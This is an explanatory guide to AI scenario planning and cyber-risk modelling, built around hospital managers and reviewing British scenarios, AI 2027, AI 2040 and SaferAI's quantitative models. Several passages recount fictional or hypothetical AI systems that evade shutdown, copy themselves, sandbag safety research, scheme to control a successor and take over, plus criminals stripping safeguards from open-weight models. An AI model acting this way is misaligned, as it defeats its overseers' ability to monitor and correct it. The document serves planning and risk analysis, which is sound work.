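Open Frontier and Slow Burn differ mainly in who has the AI. They have the same capability score and almost the same description of what AI can do. In both, AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity but remains weaker than skilled people at open-ended work and strategy.

In the Open Frontier scenario, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips. Computing power becomes scarce, and businesses switch to open-weight models that need less of it. Developers of these models nearly catch up with the leaders, partly because the leaders have slowed down. Soon anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and run it where no company can monitor it.

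Criminal groups and states use such models to automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Their targets are also easier to damage than in Slow Burn, because businesses have given AI more access and autonomy. Western regulators have little influence over the Chinese systems that much of the world uses. Occasionally operators lose control of an AI system altogether, and it gathers resources, copies itself and evades attempts to shut it down.

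A slowdown at the leading companies is therefore not necessarily good news for the hospital managers. Their risk depends on the best model that a criminal can get, which can keep improving for some time after the best model in the world has stopped.

However, the comparison with Slow Burn doesn't prove that open models make the world less secure, because the two scenarios also differ in several other ways. One is whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI, which accounts for much of the difference in the scores. The office also notes that outsiders can examine and test open models more thoroughly. The managers can use Open Frontier to find weaknesses in their plan, but it isn't evidence for or against restricting open models.

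### Other ways to build a set

The simplest common method uses two uncertainties. Planners make each one an axis of a chart and write a scenario for each of the four quadrants. Four futures are easy to remember, but everything else in each scenario has to follow from those two uncertainties.

Convergence Analysis calls the building blocks "strategic parameters", meaning uncertain features of the world that matter to AI governance. It combines three possible arrival times for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine combinations. Combining parameters can change which future seems preferable. Somebody who looks at timing alone may prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but might prefer five if making AI safe turns out to be easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

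By its account, people can reason through about four to six parameters before the combinations become too many. Hua and Belfield, who studied the enforcement of EU competition law, had five parameters and 486 combinations. They mostly considered each parameter by itself, so they missed most effects of the kind just described. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used computerised morphological analysis to find four clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis objects that such clusters are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them.

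The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, applies two axes to the narrower problem of which countries would gain power if AGI arrived. One axis is how centralised AGI development is, and the other is who benefits. RAND's summary, reprinted by geopolitic.ro (2025), describes three of the eight futures. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction. This set would help a foreign ministry more than a hospital, because the second axis describes the balance of power between countries rather than how attacks happen.

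*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has two main variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete. It draws on a larger morphological analysis. The Centre started with 25 parameters and kept the nine that would affect important decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes/no statement, such as whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. The nine statements give 512 combinations.

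The centre then excluded pairs and triplets, and explained why:

- One developer cannot be a year ahead of all its competitors while the United States is less than a year ahead of China, unless there is an international agreement on AI. This is close to a logical contradiction, since an American developer with such a lead would also be a year ahead of China.
- An arms race between the United States and China would not happen unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. This is an empirical judgement, and a doubtful one. In Open Frontier, progress slows and the two countries are still close to conflict.
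- The centre left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. It considered this future plausible, but thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers.
- It also left out futures in which AI neither speeds up its own development nor has reliable alignment, because alignment is less critical when AI is less capable.

Applied literally, these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The centre's staff then grouped these into about ten stories, so the final set depended mostly on their judgement, just as it depended mostly on the experts' vote in the British project. Twenty outside experts later commented on drafts. Some argued that an arms race could settle into a long standoff instead of a war, and the centre wrote both endings.

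The finished set has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the gradual-progress endings, researchers break the safeguards on an open-weight model, and criminals use it to overwhelm small companies and local governments with automated attacks. This closely resembles Open Frontier, but the similarity isn't strong independent confirmation, because at least two experts, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both projects, and the centre took the earlier British scenarios as support for its own method.

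### Testing the choices

Like the British office, the centre gives its scenarios no probabilities. It wants policymakers to consider each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than ask which is most probable. The office does give some indication of likelihood, though. One of its key findings is that it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. The opposite happens in Open Frontier, so the office apparently considers at least that part of the scenario unlikely. The set would be easier to use if the office said so openly. Without guidance, some readers will count the scenarios and conclude that Take-Off has about a 20% chance because it is one of five.

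The office left out new UK policy so that departments could test their own ideas against the same background. This is sensible for a country with limited influence over AI development, but Convergence Analysis points out that one actor may be able to change a condition that another must treat as fixed. Scenarios for the American government would be much less useful without American policy, because export controls and rules for AI companies could determine which future occurs.

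In 2023 this choice also made every scenario difficult. Most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, so the office deliberately excluded largely favourable futures. The gloom of that set therefore reflects the choice and is not a finding about AI. The office conceded that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030.

Augmented Growth breaks the rule because its high security score depends partly on safety standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK. A department testing a proposal for international standards in this scenario will find that Britain has already agreed to some. A wider criticism is that scenario sets like this do not show what a government must be able to do in a crisis.

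Selection by vote has a different weakness. In 2023 the office wanted diverse and interesting scenarios, but when people vote for scenarios individually, five popular choices can resemble one another and leave an important future uncovered. The office later found that two of its five, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, overlapped, and merged them into Take-Off. Both described AI systems that people struggled to control, but they had opposite scores for access, 5 and 1. The merger removed the future in which extremely capable AI was open to everyone. The office also lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 when it turned "AI Wild West" into Open Frontier.

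As a result, none of the 2026 scenarios combines continued or accelerating progress with wide access to the best models. The office argues, as in the last row of the hospital example, that faster progress would give large companies more control. But it also notes that the gap between open and closed models has shrunk despite rapid progress, which partly contradicts this argument, and a three-month delay gives a hospital very little time to prepare. The other two sets include scenarios closer to the missing combination. RAND has "Cold War 2", and the centre added a decentralised ending to its fastest scenario after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models.

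The British scenarios also assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The office concedes that laws, habits or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable. But in the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. Capability and adoption are not independent in these scenarios, although the office recommends in its glossary that the factors in a scenario set should be. The Centre for Future Generations avoided this problem by treating widespread use and job losses as consequences of other factors and leaving them out of its list of nine factors.

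The assumption hides the risk that attackers may adopt AI much faster than defenders. Unlike a hospital, a criminal doesn't need to get approval from a legal department or train thousands of nurses before using it. The office reports that only about a quarter of British firms use AI, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms do. If adoption grows slowly while models improve quickly, hospitals with little AI of their own could face attackers with excellent AI.

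The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It wanted to know how the health system could deploy and govern advanced AI, so it assumed high capability and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Those three suit its purpose but leave out Open Frontier, the scenario in which criminals gain most from AI. The hospital managers should add it back and write a harsher version, with capability raised to 3 and their own adoption of AI lowered to 1. They should also check whether they could still restore patient records if several hospitals lost their networks in the same week.

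## Writing one dated storyline

Unlike a scenario set, which describes several versions of 2030, a dated storyline shows the hospital managers how much time they would have between one event and the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI that outperforms people at everything.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The authors wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next and writing the following period until they reached an ending. They scrapped the story and started over many times, with no particular ending in mind. In the first ending they finished, AI kills nearly everyone. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

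For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They also took comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant played a government, company or other actor and pursued its interests.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had tried this before, in 2021, with *What 2026 Looks Like*. He got many things wrong but foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that the piece probably grew out of a workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank, where people wrote short accounts of possible futures.

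Unlike most scenario writers, Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, so AI 2027 is a forecast as well as a scenario. They also wanted to make claims specific enough for others to check years later.

AI 2027 places much more confidence in the first part of its story than in the rest. In its story, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI from 2027, so past trends stop being a good guide. In that one year, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that this change happens up to five times faster or slower, taking between ten weeks and five years.

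### From automated research to a 6–4 vote

OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. A "progress multiplier" measures how much they speed up its work. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Agent-1, the first such model, reaches 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the multiplier only rises to 4, because more code is of limited use when people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Agent-4, which is better at research than any human, raises it to 50 in September.

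Meanwhile, China has pulled its researchers into one national project, but it has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal an OpenBrain model only once, because the company will then tighten security. So they wait for a better model and steal Agent-2 in February 2027, just as the US government is adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

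By August the Chinese project is two months behind. Officials in both countries fear that even a short lead could give the other side a decisive military advantage. The White House draws up plans to hand other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain and asks the Pentagon how it might attack Chinese data centres. In Beijing, some officials urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips that American AI runs on. China also proposes an arms control treaty, without success.

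In this part of the story, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outside users. Because it keeps Agent-3 for its own use, Britain still hasn't been told about the model in May 2027, two months after it was built. Britain gets limited access only in August, when the White House wants its allies' goodwill. A British official who believed none of the rest of the story could still use this detail by checking existing agreements for the same loophole.

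In September, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developer did not intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. Agent-4 now plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-3, which helps monitor Agent-4, notices that copies of it get better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if they had been deliberately doing it badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated work, though each of these signs could have an innocent explanation.

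A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the government puts its own people on a committee that oversees the company. Some researchers want to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two systems design a common successor, which releases biological weapons in 2030.

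In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way and locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. They build a less capable model whose reasoning they can read in English, while the President gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power to keep it ahead of China. OpenBrain builds a safe superintelligence in April 2028, and the United States and China agree on a treaty that summer. The authors don't recommend this course. *AI 202X*, a forum post that builds on the scenario, quotes them as saying that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can make AI safe.

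The path to the vote depends on at least eight assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| AI keeps speeding up AI research | The events of 2027 take several years, and institutions have time to react |
| One American company is well ahead of the others | Several companies have to agree before any of them can safely slow down |
| China can steal a leading model | China is further behind, so slowing down costs the United States less |
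| Both governments think a lead of a few months could be decisive | They negotiate a treaty before Agent-4 exists |
| Training gives Agent-4 goals that its developer did not intend | The main danger comes from the people who control it |
| Weaker AI systems and human staff catch it | Nobody has any evidence to vote on |
| The evidence is alarming but inconclusive | The company shuts Agent-4 down at once, or ignores the warning |
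| A leak brings the government into the decision | A few executives decide in private |

The authors themselves doubt some of these assumptions. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. By early 2026 several American companies were competing closely for the lead, so the AI Futures Project wrote another story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. The story also drops the assumption that OpenBrain would shut Agent-4 down.

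### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

If the eight assumptions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 80% each, it is 17%. It would be much lower if the dates, the size of China's lag and the margin of the vote also had to be correct.

The assumptions in AI 2027 affect one another. For example, a model that can automate research is more worth stealing, and a successful theft makes a race more likely. Multiplying the percentages still works if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. But people who estimate these chances need to say whether they are assuming the earlier steps, because a theft that seems unlikely today may be likely in a world that already has Agent-2.

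Readers rarely do this multiplication, and added detail tends to make a storyline seem more likely to them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. But both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because every future with both events includes the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

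AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 post on using storylines to test policies, warns that writers too may overestimate the likelihood of a scenario they have written out in painstaking detail, because they can picture it so easily. Scrapping AI 2027 and starting again many times may have helped its writers notice weak steps, but it won't have removed this bias, since each new draft also made the events they kept more familiar.

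However, an outcome can be likely even if a particular story leading to it is not. A company could lose control of a misaligned model without the theft, leak or committee in AI 2027. That would take little more than AI good enough to run much of the company's research, training that gives it the wrong goals, and staff who fail to notice in time. The chance of losing control is the total across all the stories that end that way, including AI 2027. A planner who rejects the Chinese theft therefore has good reason to doubt that story, but only weak reason to stop worrying about misaligned AI.

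### The dispute over the dates

The most detailed published criticism of AI 2027 concerns the model behind its dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the model's assumptions and structure. Its author, a computational physicist who had some familiarity with AI but did not claim to be an expert, found that the model was a fairly simple program of about 300 lines. Much of his criticism targets its "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before.

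Suppose that fully automating coding requires a horizon of one working year. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, AI would reach that point in 37 months. If the requirement is ten working years, it would take 51 months. On the accelerating branch described earlier, the two dates are 25 and 29 months away, and even a horizon of a million years would arrive within 40 months. Choosing such a curve therefore largely determines the forecast date, however capable the modeller thinks AI has to be.

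Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, released an updated model in June 2025. titotal agreed that it was better but maintained most of his objections. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the criticism but still defends using such models. Its author had already experimented with the code and found the curve suspicious enough to set its probability to almost zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

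The authors replied that their model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let other people see where the dates came from and improve on them. titotal thinks a model should have a strong theoretical justification or fit existing data well before anyone bases decisions on it. That standard is safer for a large, irreversible decision. A flawed model can still help people find the assumption they disagree about, as it did here, but its output shouldn't determine the date by which a hospital must finish rebuilding its network.

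The title "AI 2027" caused a separate misunderstanding. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because a forecast often has a long tail of later years. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 13% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. The explanation is consistent, though a reader who saw only the title could easily have missed the distinction.

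For the security plot, the speed of events matters more than the year they start. A theft and a race could happen as easily in 2032 as in 2027. But the committee's choice is painful because a two-month lead is worth so much when AI multiplies the pace of research by 50. If the multiplier stayed near 4, the safety team could ask for a month of tests and give up much less.

Readers have also questioned the plot. Agent-4 does superhuman research and runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, yet in the slowdown ending it lets the committee lock its shared memory. One author called this a good objection. He replied that Agent-4 might be much worse at company politics than at research, and that the committee could act before Agent-4 found out. He also accepted that readers could find the slowdown ending less plausible because of this problem. That is probably the right conclusion, since the ending needs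 both explanations, or something like them, to hold when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### Testing a policy inside a storyline

Writing a story that probably won't happen can still show that a policy wouldn't work. The AI Futures Project calls this method "scenario scrutiny". Someone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible, concrete scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next. If they can't write one, the policy probably has a serious weakness. Ordinary scenario planning means exploring several futures and preparing for each, while scenario scrutiny means testing and improving a single plan.

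The group's clearest example is legal liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and the rest of AI 2027 unfolds as written. In September 2027, OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using a model that may be misaligned while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but the threat of a future lawsuit has little influence on executives who think that stopping would give China the lead. If they lose control of Agent-4, the courts that would enforce the law may no longer exist.

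Whether the threat of damages helps depends on the story. If criminals use a commercial model to attack hospitals, the courts and the company both survive, so the threat might persuade the company to monitor its customers more carefully. The post accepts this and suggests that people who propose a modest measure should describe a future in which it would help, then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to change their main story to reach it.

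A policy can also fail because its supporters stop the story too early. Many people want the United States to "beat China" to artificial general intelligence. The post considers what the US government would do if it succeeded and China were a year behind. It might sabotage Chinese data centres, sell China the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. These choices carry very different risks of war, and the slogan doesn't help the government choose between them.

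The AI Futures Project looks for unrealistic behaviour by asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their own interests. An international agreement fails this test if the writer forgets that each country will look for ways to cheat. One reader objected that real leaders act out of ego or on a whim. The group replied that a plan can rely on irrational behaviour as long as its writer gives a reason to expect it.

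The hospital managers could try this with their own plan. Suppose they intend to restore patient records from an offline copy within three days of an attack. In their one-page story, criminals lock the network on a Monday. On Tuesday the managers fetch the copy and discover that only the outside contractor knows how to rebuild the servers it runs on. The contractor's own systems are down because the criminals got in through them, and eleven other hospital groups are calling for the same engineers. The copy is intact, but the managers miss their three-day target. They could train two of their own staff to rebuild the servers, which would help in almost any attack.

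Passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is good. The post compares passing to having a blueprint in a construction bid. A client should insist on seeing one, but it isn't enough to win the contract. Scenarios also take longer to read than a list of principles, and readers can get caught up in minor details. The greatest danger, according to the post, is planning too closely around one story, so it recommends policies that would work in many other stories.

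### Working backwards from a wanted outcome

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a storyline of what they think should happen, though they also consider it plausible enough to aim for. *AI 2040* recommends a course called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Semafor reports that the plan involves a temporary pause in research on the most advanced AI while the industry makes development safer. Scott Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

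Working backwards led the AI Futures Project to change its plan. It wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. Neither would trust such an agreement without a way to check what the other was doing in its data centres, and much of the necessary technology did not exist. The project therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and also gave this work a higher priority in its real policy advice.

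An unlikely step makes AI 2027 less accurate as a forecast. In Plan A, such a step may instead be a task to work on, if people can make it more likely. For example, governments can pay engineers to develop ways of verifying an agreement. It is much harder to get the right politicians to hold the right beliefs at the right time.

Tóth Csaba, a reader who admired the scenario, raised this problem in a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement. He argues that the plan assumes political leaders will have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. Most politicians, he says, treat AI policy and relations with China as separate issues. He also thinks the plan neglects the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies, which could be popular with voters who dislike them. The omission is surprising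 because the slowdown ending of AI 2027 includes a partial takeover of this kind.

A takeover might make an agreement with China easier, because the government would control every large American project, or harder, because officials might want the technology for themselves. Either way, both countries would need a way to check each other's data centres. Governments could start that part of Plan A now without knowing whether the rest of the story will come true.

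## Tracing the steps from capability to harm and estimating their likelihood

The hospital managers can learn from the story of the shared contractor how an attack could unfold, but not how much to spend on preventing it. They can't work that out from AI companies' test results alone either. If a new model solves 60% of the exercises in a hacking test, where the old one solved 20%, the hospitals' risk might hardly change, triple or rise tenfold. The increase depends on how many criminals can use the model, which part of an attack was holding them back, and what the hospitals have done to stop them.

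In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick broke risk down into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? A score on a hacking test does not answer any of these questions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats such scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. The paper defines risk modelling as a combination of scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A complete scenario names the event that starts it, the conditions it needs, the later events in causal order, the barriers that might stop it, and the final harm.

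AI companies usually take a simpler approach, deciding in advance that a certain level of dangerous capability will trigger certain safeguards. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that a company using this approach never measures the risk, so it cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough.

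### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used diagrams to trace accidents. One such diagram, the *fault tree*, starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. The managers might write "we cannot restore patient records within three days" at the top. For that to happen, criminals must lock the live records AND the backups must be unusable. The backups are unusable if the criminals have reached them too OR if nobody is free to rebuild the servers.

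The managers then give each basic event a probability. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that criminals lock the live records. If they do, there is a 40% chance that they also reach the backups and a 30% chance that nobody can rebuild the servers in time. If these two events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 0.4 + 0.3 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 58%. The chance of the harm at the top is 0.02 × 0.58, or about 1.2% a year.

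A fault tree also yields the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. The two here are locked records with lost backups and locked records with no engineers. If the managers separate the backups and cut the chance of losing them from 40% to 5%, the 58% only drops to about 34%, because the other route is still open. If they also train their own staff and cut the chance of having no engineers from 30% to 5%, it drops to about 10%.

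An *event tree* works forward from a starting event to its possible outcomes. At each branch, a barrier either holds or fails. The analyst supplies the number of starting events per year and the probability at each branch, then calculates the expected yearly frequency of each outcome, including those in which someone stops the attack.

A *Bayesian network* is a more flexible diagram in which each node is an event or a quantity, and arrows show which nodes depend on which. The analyst has to supply a probability for each node under every state of the nodes that feed into it. These networks can combine many kinds of evidence about AI systems and the world. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using them to set limits on AI cyber risk, with benchmarks and simulated attacks among the inputs.

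The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that managers can update its estimates when they get new evidence. Suppose a hospital's managers think there is a 50% chance that the criminals who target them have a strong AI model. Criminals with a strong model take over a hospital's computer network in 40% of the attempts that reach this stage, and those without one do so in 20%. Then a neighbouring hospital reports that a gang of the same kind took over its computer network. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the gang has a strong model rises to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 67%. The managers should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the gang's next attempt to reach this stage will succeed from 30% to 33%.

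All three diagrams suit the hospital's problem, in which an attacker has to get past a series of barriers. They are less suited to cases where AI is the actor, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. For those cases, Touzet and colleagues suggest system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for unsafe instructions. For example, an automated checker might approve a dangerous request while the human who could overrule it is delayed.

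### A worked event tree

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year on 100 hospital groups like this one. Each attempt has to pass four steps. AI then makes the second step easier and draws in more criminals, so the number of attempts rises to 150. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Step | Chance without AI | Attempts remaining | Chance with AI | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals start an attempt | | 100 | | 150 |
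| They get in through the contractor's login | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 75 |
| They take control of the hospital's main network | 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 30 |
| They stay unnoticed until they are ready | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 15 |
| They lock the patient records | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 6 |

Without AI, two attempts in 100 succeed, which gives each group the 2% yearly risk that the managers had assumed. With AI, six succeed. At £20 million for each successful attack, a group's expected loss rises from £400,000 to £1.2 million a year. Criminals also take control of 30 networks a year instead of 10, and each one needs cleaning up even if the attack then fails.

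The threefold rise is the product of two changes. The number of attempts grew by a factor of 1.5, which Murray and colleagues call *volume uplift*, and the chance that an attempt succeeds doubled, which they call *efficacy uplift*. They also describe *target uplift*, in which criminals use AI to attack larger or better-defended victims than before.

AI can make the most difference at the steps where attackers were most likely to fail without it. If the first step of an attack has a 0.5 chance of success and the second has a 0.2 chance, AI can at most double the first but can raise the second fivefold. A model that made criminals certain to succeed at the first step and no better at the others would double their overall chance of success, while one that only raised the second step from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple it. The second model would be more dangerous, even if the first scored higher on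 a test.

Defenders can work on any of the four steps, because halving the chance of any one halves the number of successful attacks. So the managers should look for the step that is cheapest to make harder, which may have nothing to do with AI. For example, they could switch off the contractor's login except when the scanners need servicing.

### Steps and victims that depend on each other

As with the steps of a storyline, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one refers to attempts that have passed the earlier steps. People often use an average for all attackers instead. Suppose half the attempts come from skilled criminals, whose chances at the four steps are 0.8, 0.35, 0.8 and 0.65, and half from beginners, whose chances are 0.2, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.15. Skilled criminals succeed in 14.6% of their attempts and beginners in almost none, so about 7% of all attempts succeed.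 Multiplying the average chances at each step (0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4) gives only 2%.

The average is misleading because most beginners drop out at the first step. Skilled criminals make 40 of the 50 attempts that get in, so 29% of the 50 pass the second step, not 20%. In this example, using the average changes the answer more than AI did.

AI can create the same problem, since a criminal with a good model may get better at every step at once. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking experts to estimate the chance of each step, given success at the previous one and a particular level of AI capability. This makes their Bayesian network somewhat less flexible. It estimates the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but an analyst can't use it to infer the chance of one step from success at another.

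The risks to different victims can also be linked. If twelve hospital groups each have a 2% yearly risk of a successful attack, together they should expect 0.24 successful attacks a year, whether or not they share a contractor. If their risks are independent, there is almost no chance that all twelve will be hit in the same year. That chance rises to 2% if attackers can only get in through a shared contractor's login and one break-in there exposes every group. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but only the second would overwhelm the national response team.

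Analysts can describe such links with a *copula*, a function that joins the probability distributions of several risks and specifies how strongly they move together. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for failures that spread between systems, but note that the right one can be hard to choose. The managers can learn more than a copula would tell them, with less effort, by asking who else uses their contractor.

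### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Nobody knows that AI will raise the second step to exactly 0.4. Suppose the managers think 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 are equally likely, and so are 75, 150 and 300 attempts. The number of successful attacks a year could then take any of these nine values:

| Attempts | Second step 0.2 | Second step 0.4 | Second step 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
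| 150 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 300 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

The middle value is still 6, but the average is 8.2 because the high values lie further from the middle than the low ones. There is a one-in-three chance of 12 or more, which a manager who saw only the 6 would not know.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* does the same with many uncertain inputs and finer ranges. The analyst replaces each number with a probability distribution. A computer draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The recorded results show the range of answers and how often each occurs.

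The draws have to reflect any links between the inputs. Someone who expects AI to help criminals a great deal will probably choose high values for both the second step and the number of attempts. If the two values always rise and fall together, the only possible results are 1.5, 6 and 24, and the average rises to 10.5. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the values in a single draw from one expert and use another expert for the next.

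Even perfect inputs would leave some uncertainty. If the true average were six successful attacks a year, the yearly count would still vary by chance, falling between three and ten in about 90% of years. More research can narrow the range of plausible averages but can't remove this yearly variation, so good risk modelers report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Running more simulations also can't make the results more accurate than the distributions people chose as inputs.

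### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

Where there are too few past events to count, analysts get those distributions through *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites a precedent: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the method to estimate the risks of power plants. The paper describes an early study in which SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts how likely attackers would be to complete one step of an attack if they had an AI model able to solve a given test problem.

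Murray and colleagues extended this to nine complete attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each attack, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying these gives an expected yearly loss in dollars. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics.

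The researchers first used published data and a specialist's review to estimate each risk in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how those estimates would change if attackers had AI that could solve increasingly hard problems from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers, a version of the *Delphi method*. A single attack required 50 such estimates from each person, so the nine experts covered only one, ransomware against small enterprises. For the other eight attacks, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer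 as five different imaginary experts, and had one human specialist check for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, attackers using the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without it. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the nine attacks, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

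In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The language model's explanation was partly that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But at least some of the apparent reduction comes from the method, because the language model's ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates. As in the table of nine values, a few very high possibilities raise the average, so cutting them off lowers the expected damage even if the real risk is unchanged.

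The language model's estimates were also more conservative than the human experts'. On the one attack that both assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times the model's estimate. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a value a third of the starting estimate, apparently without having looked at that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

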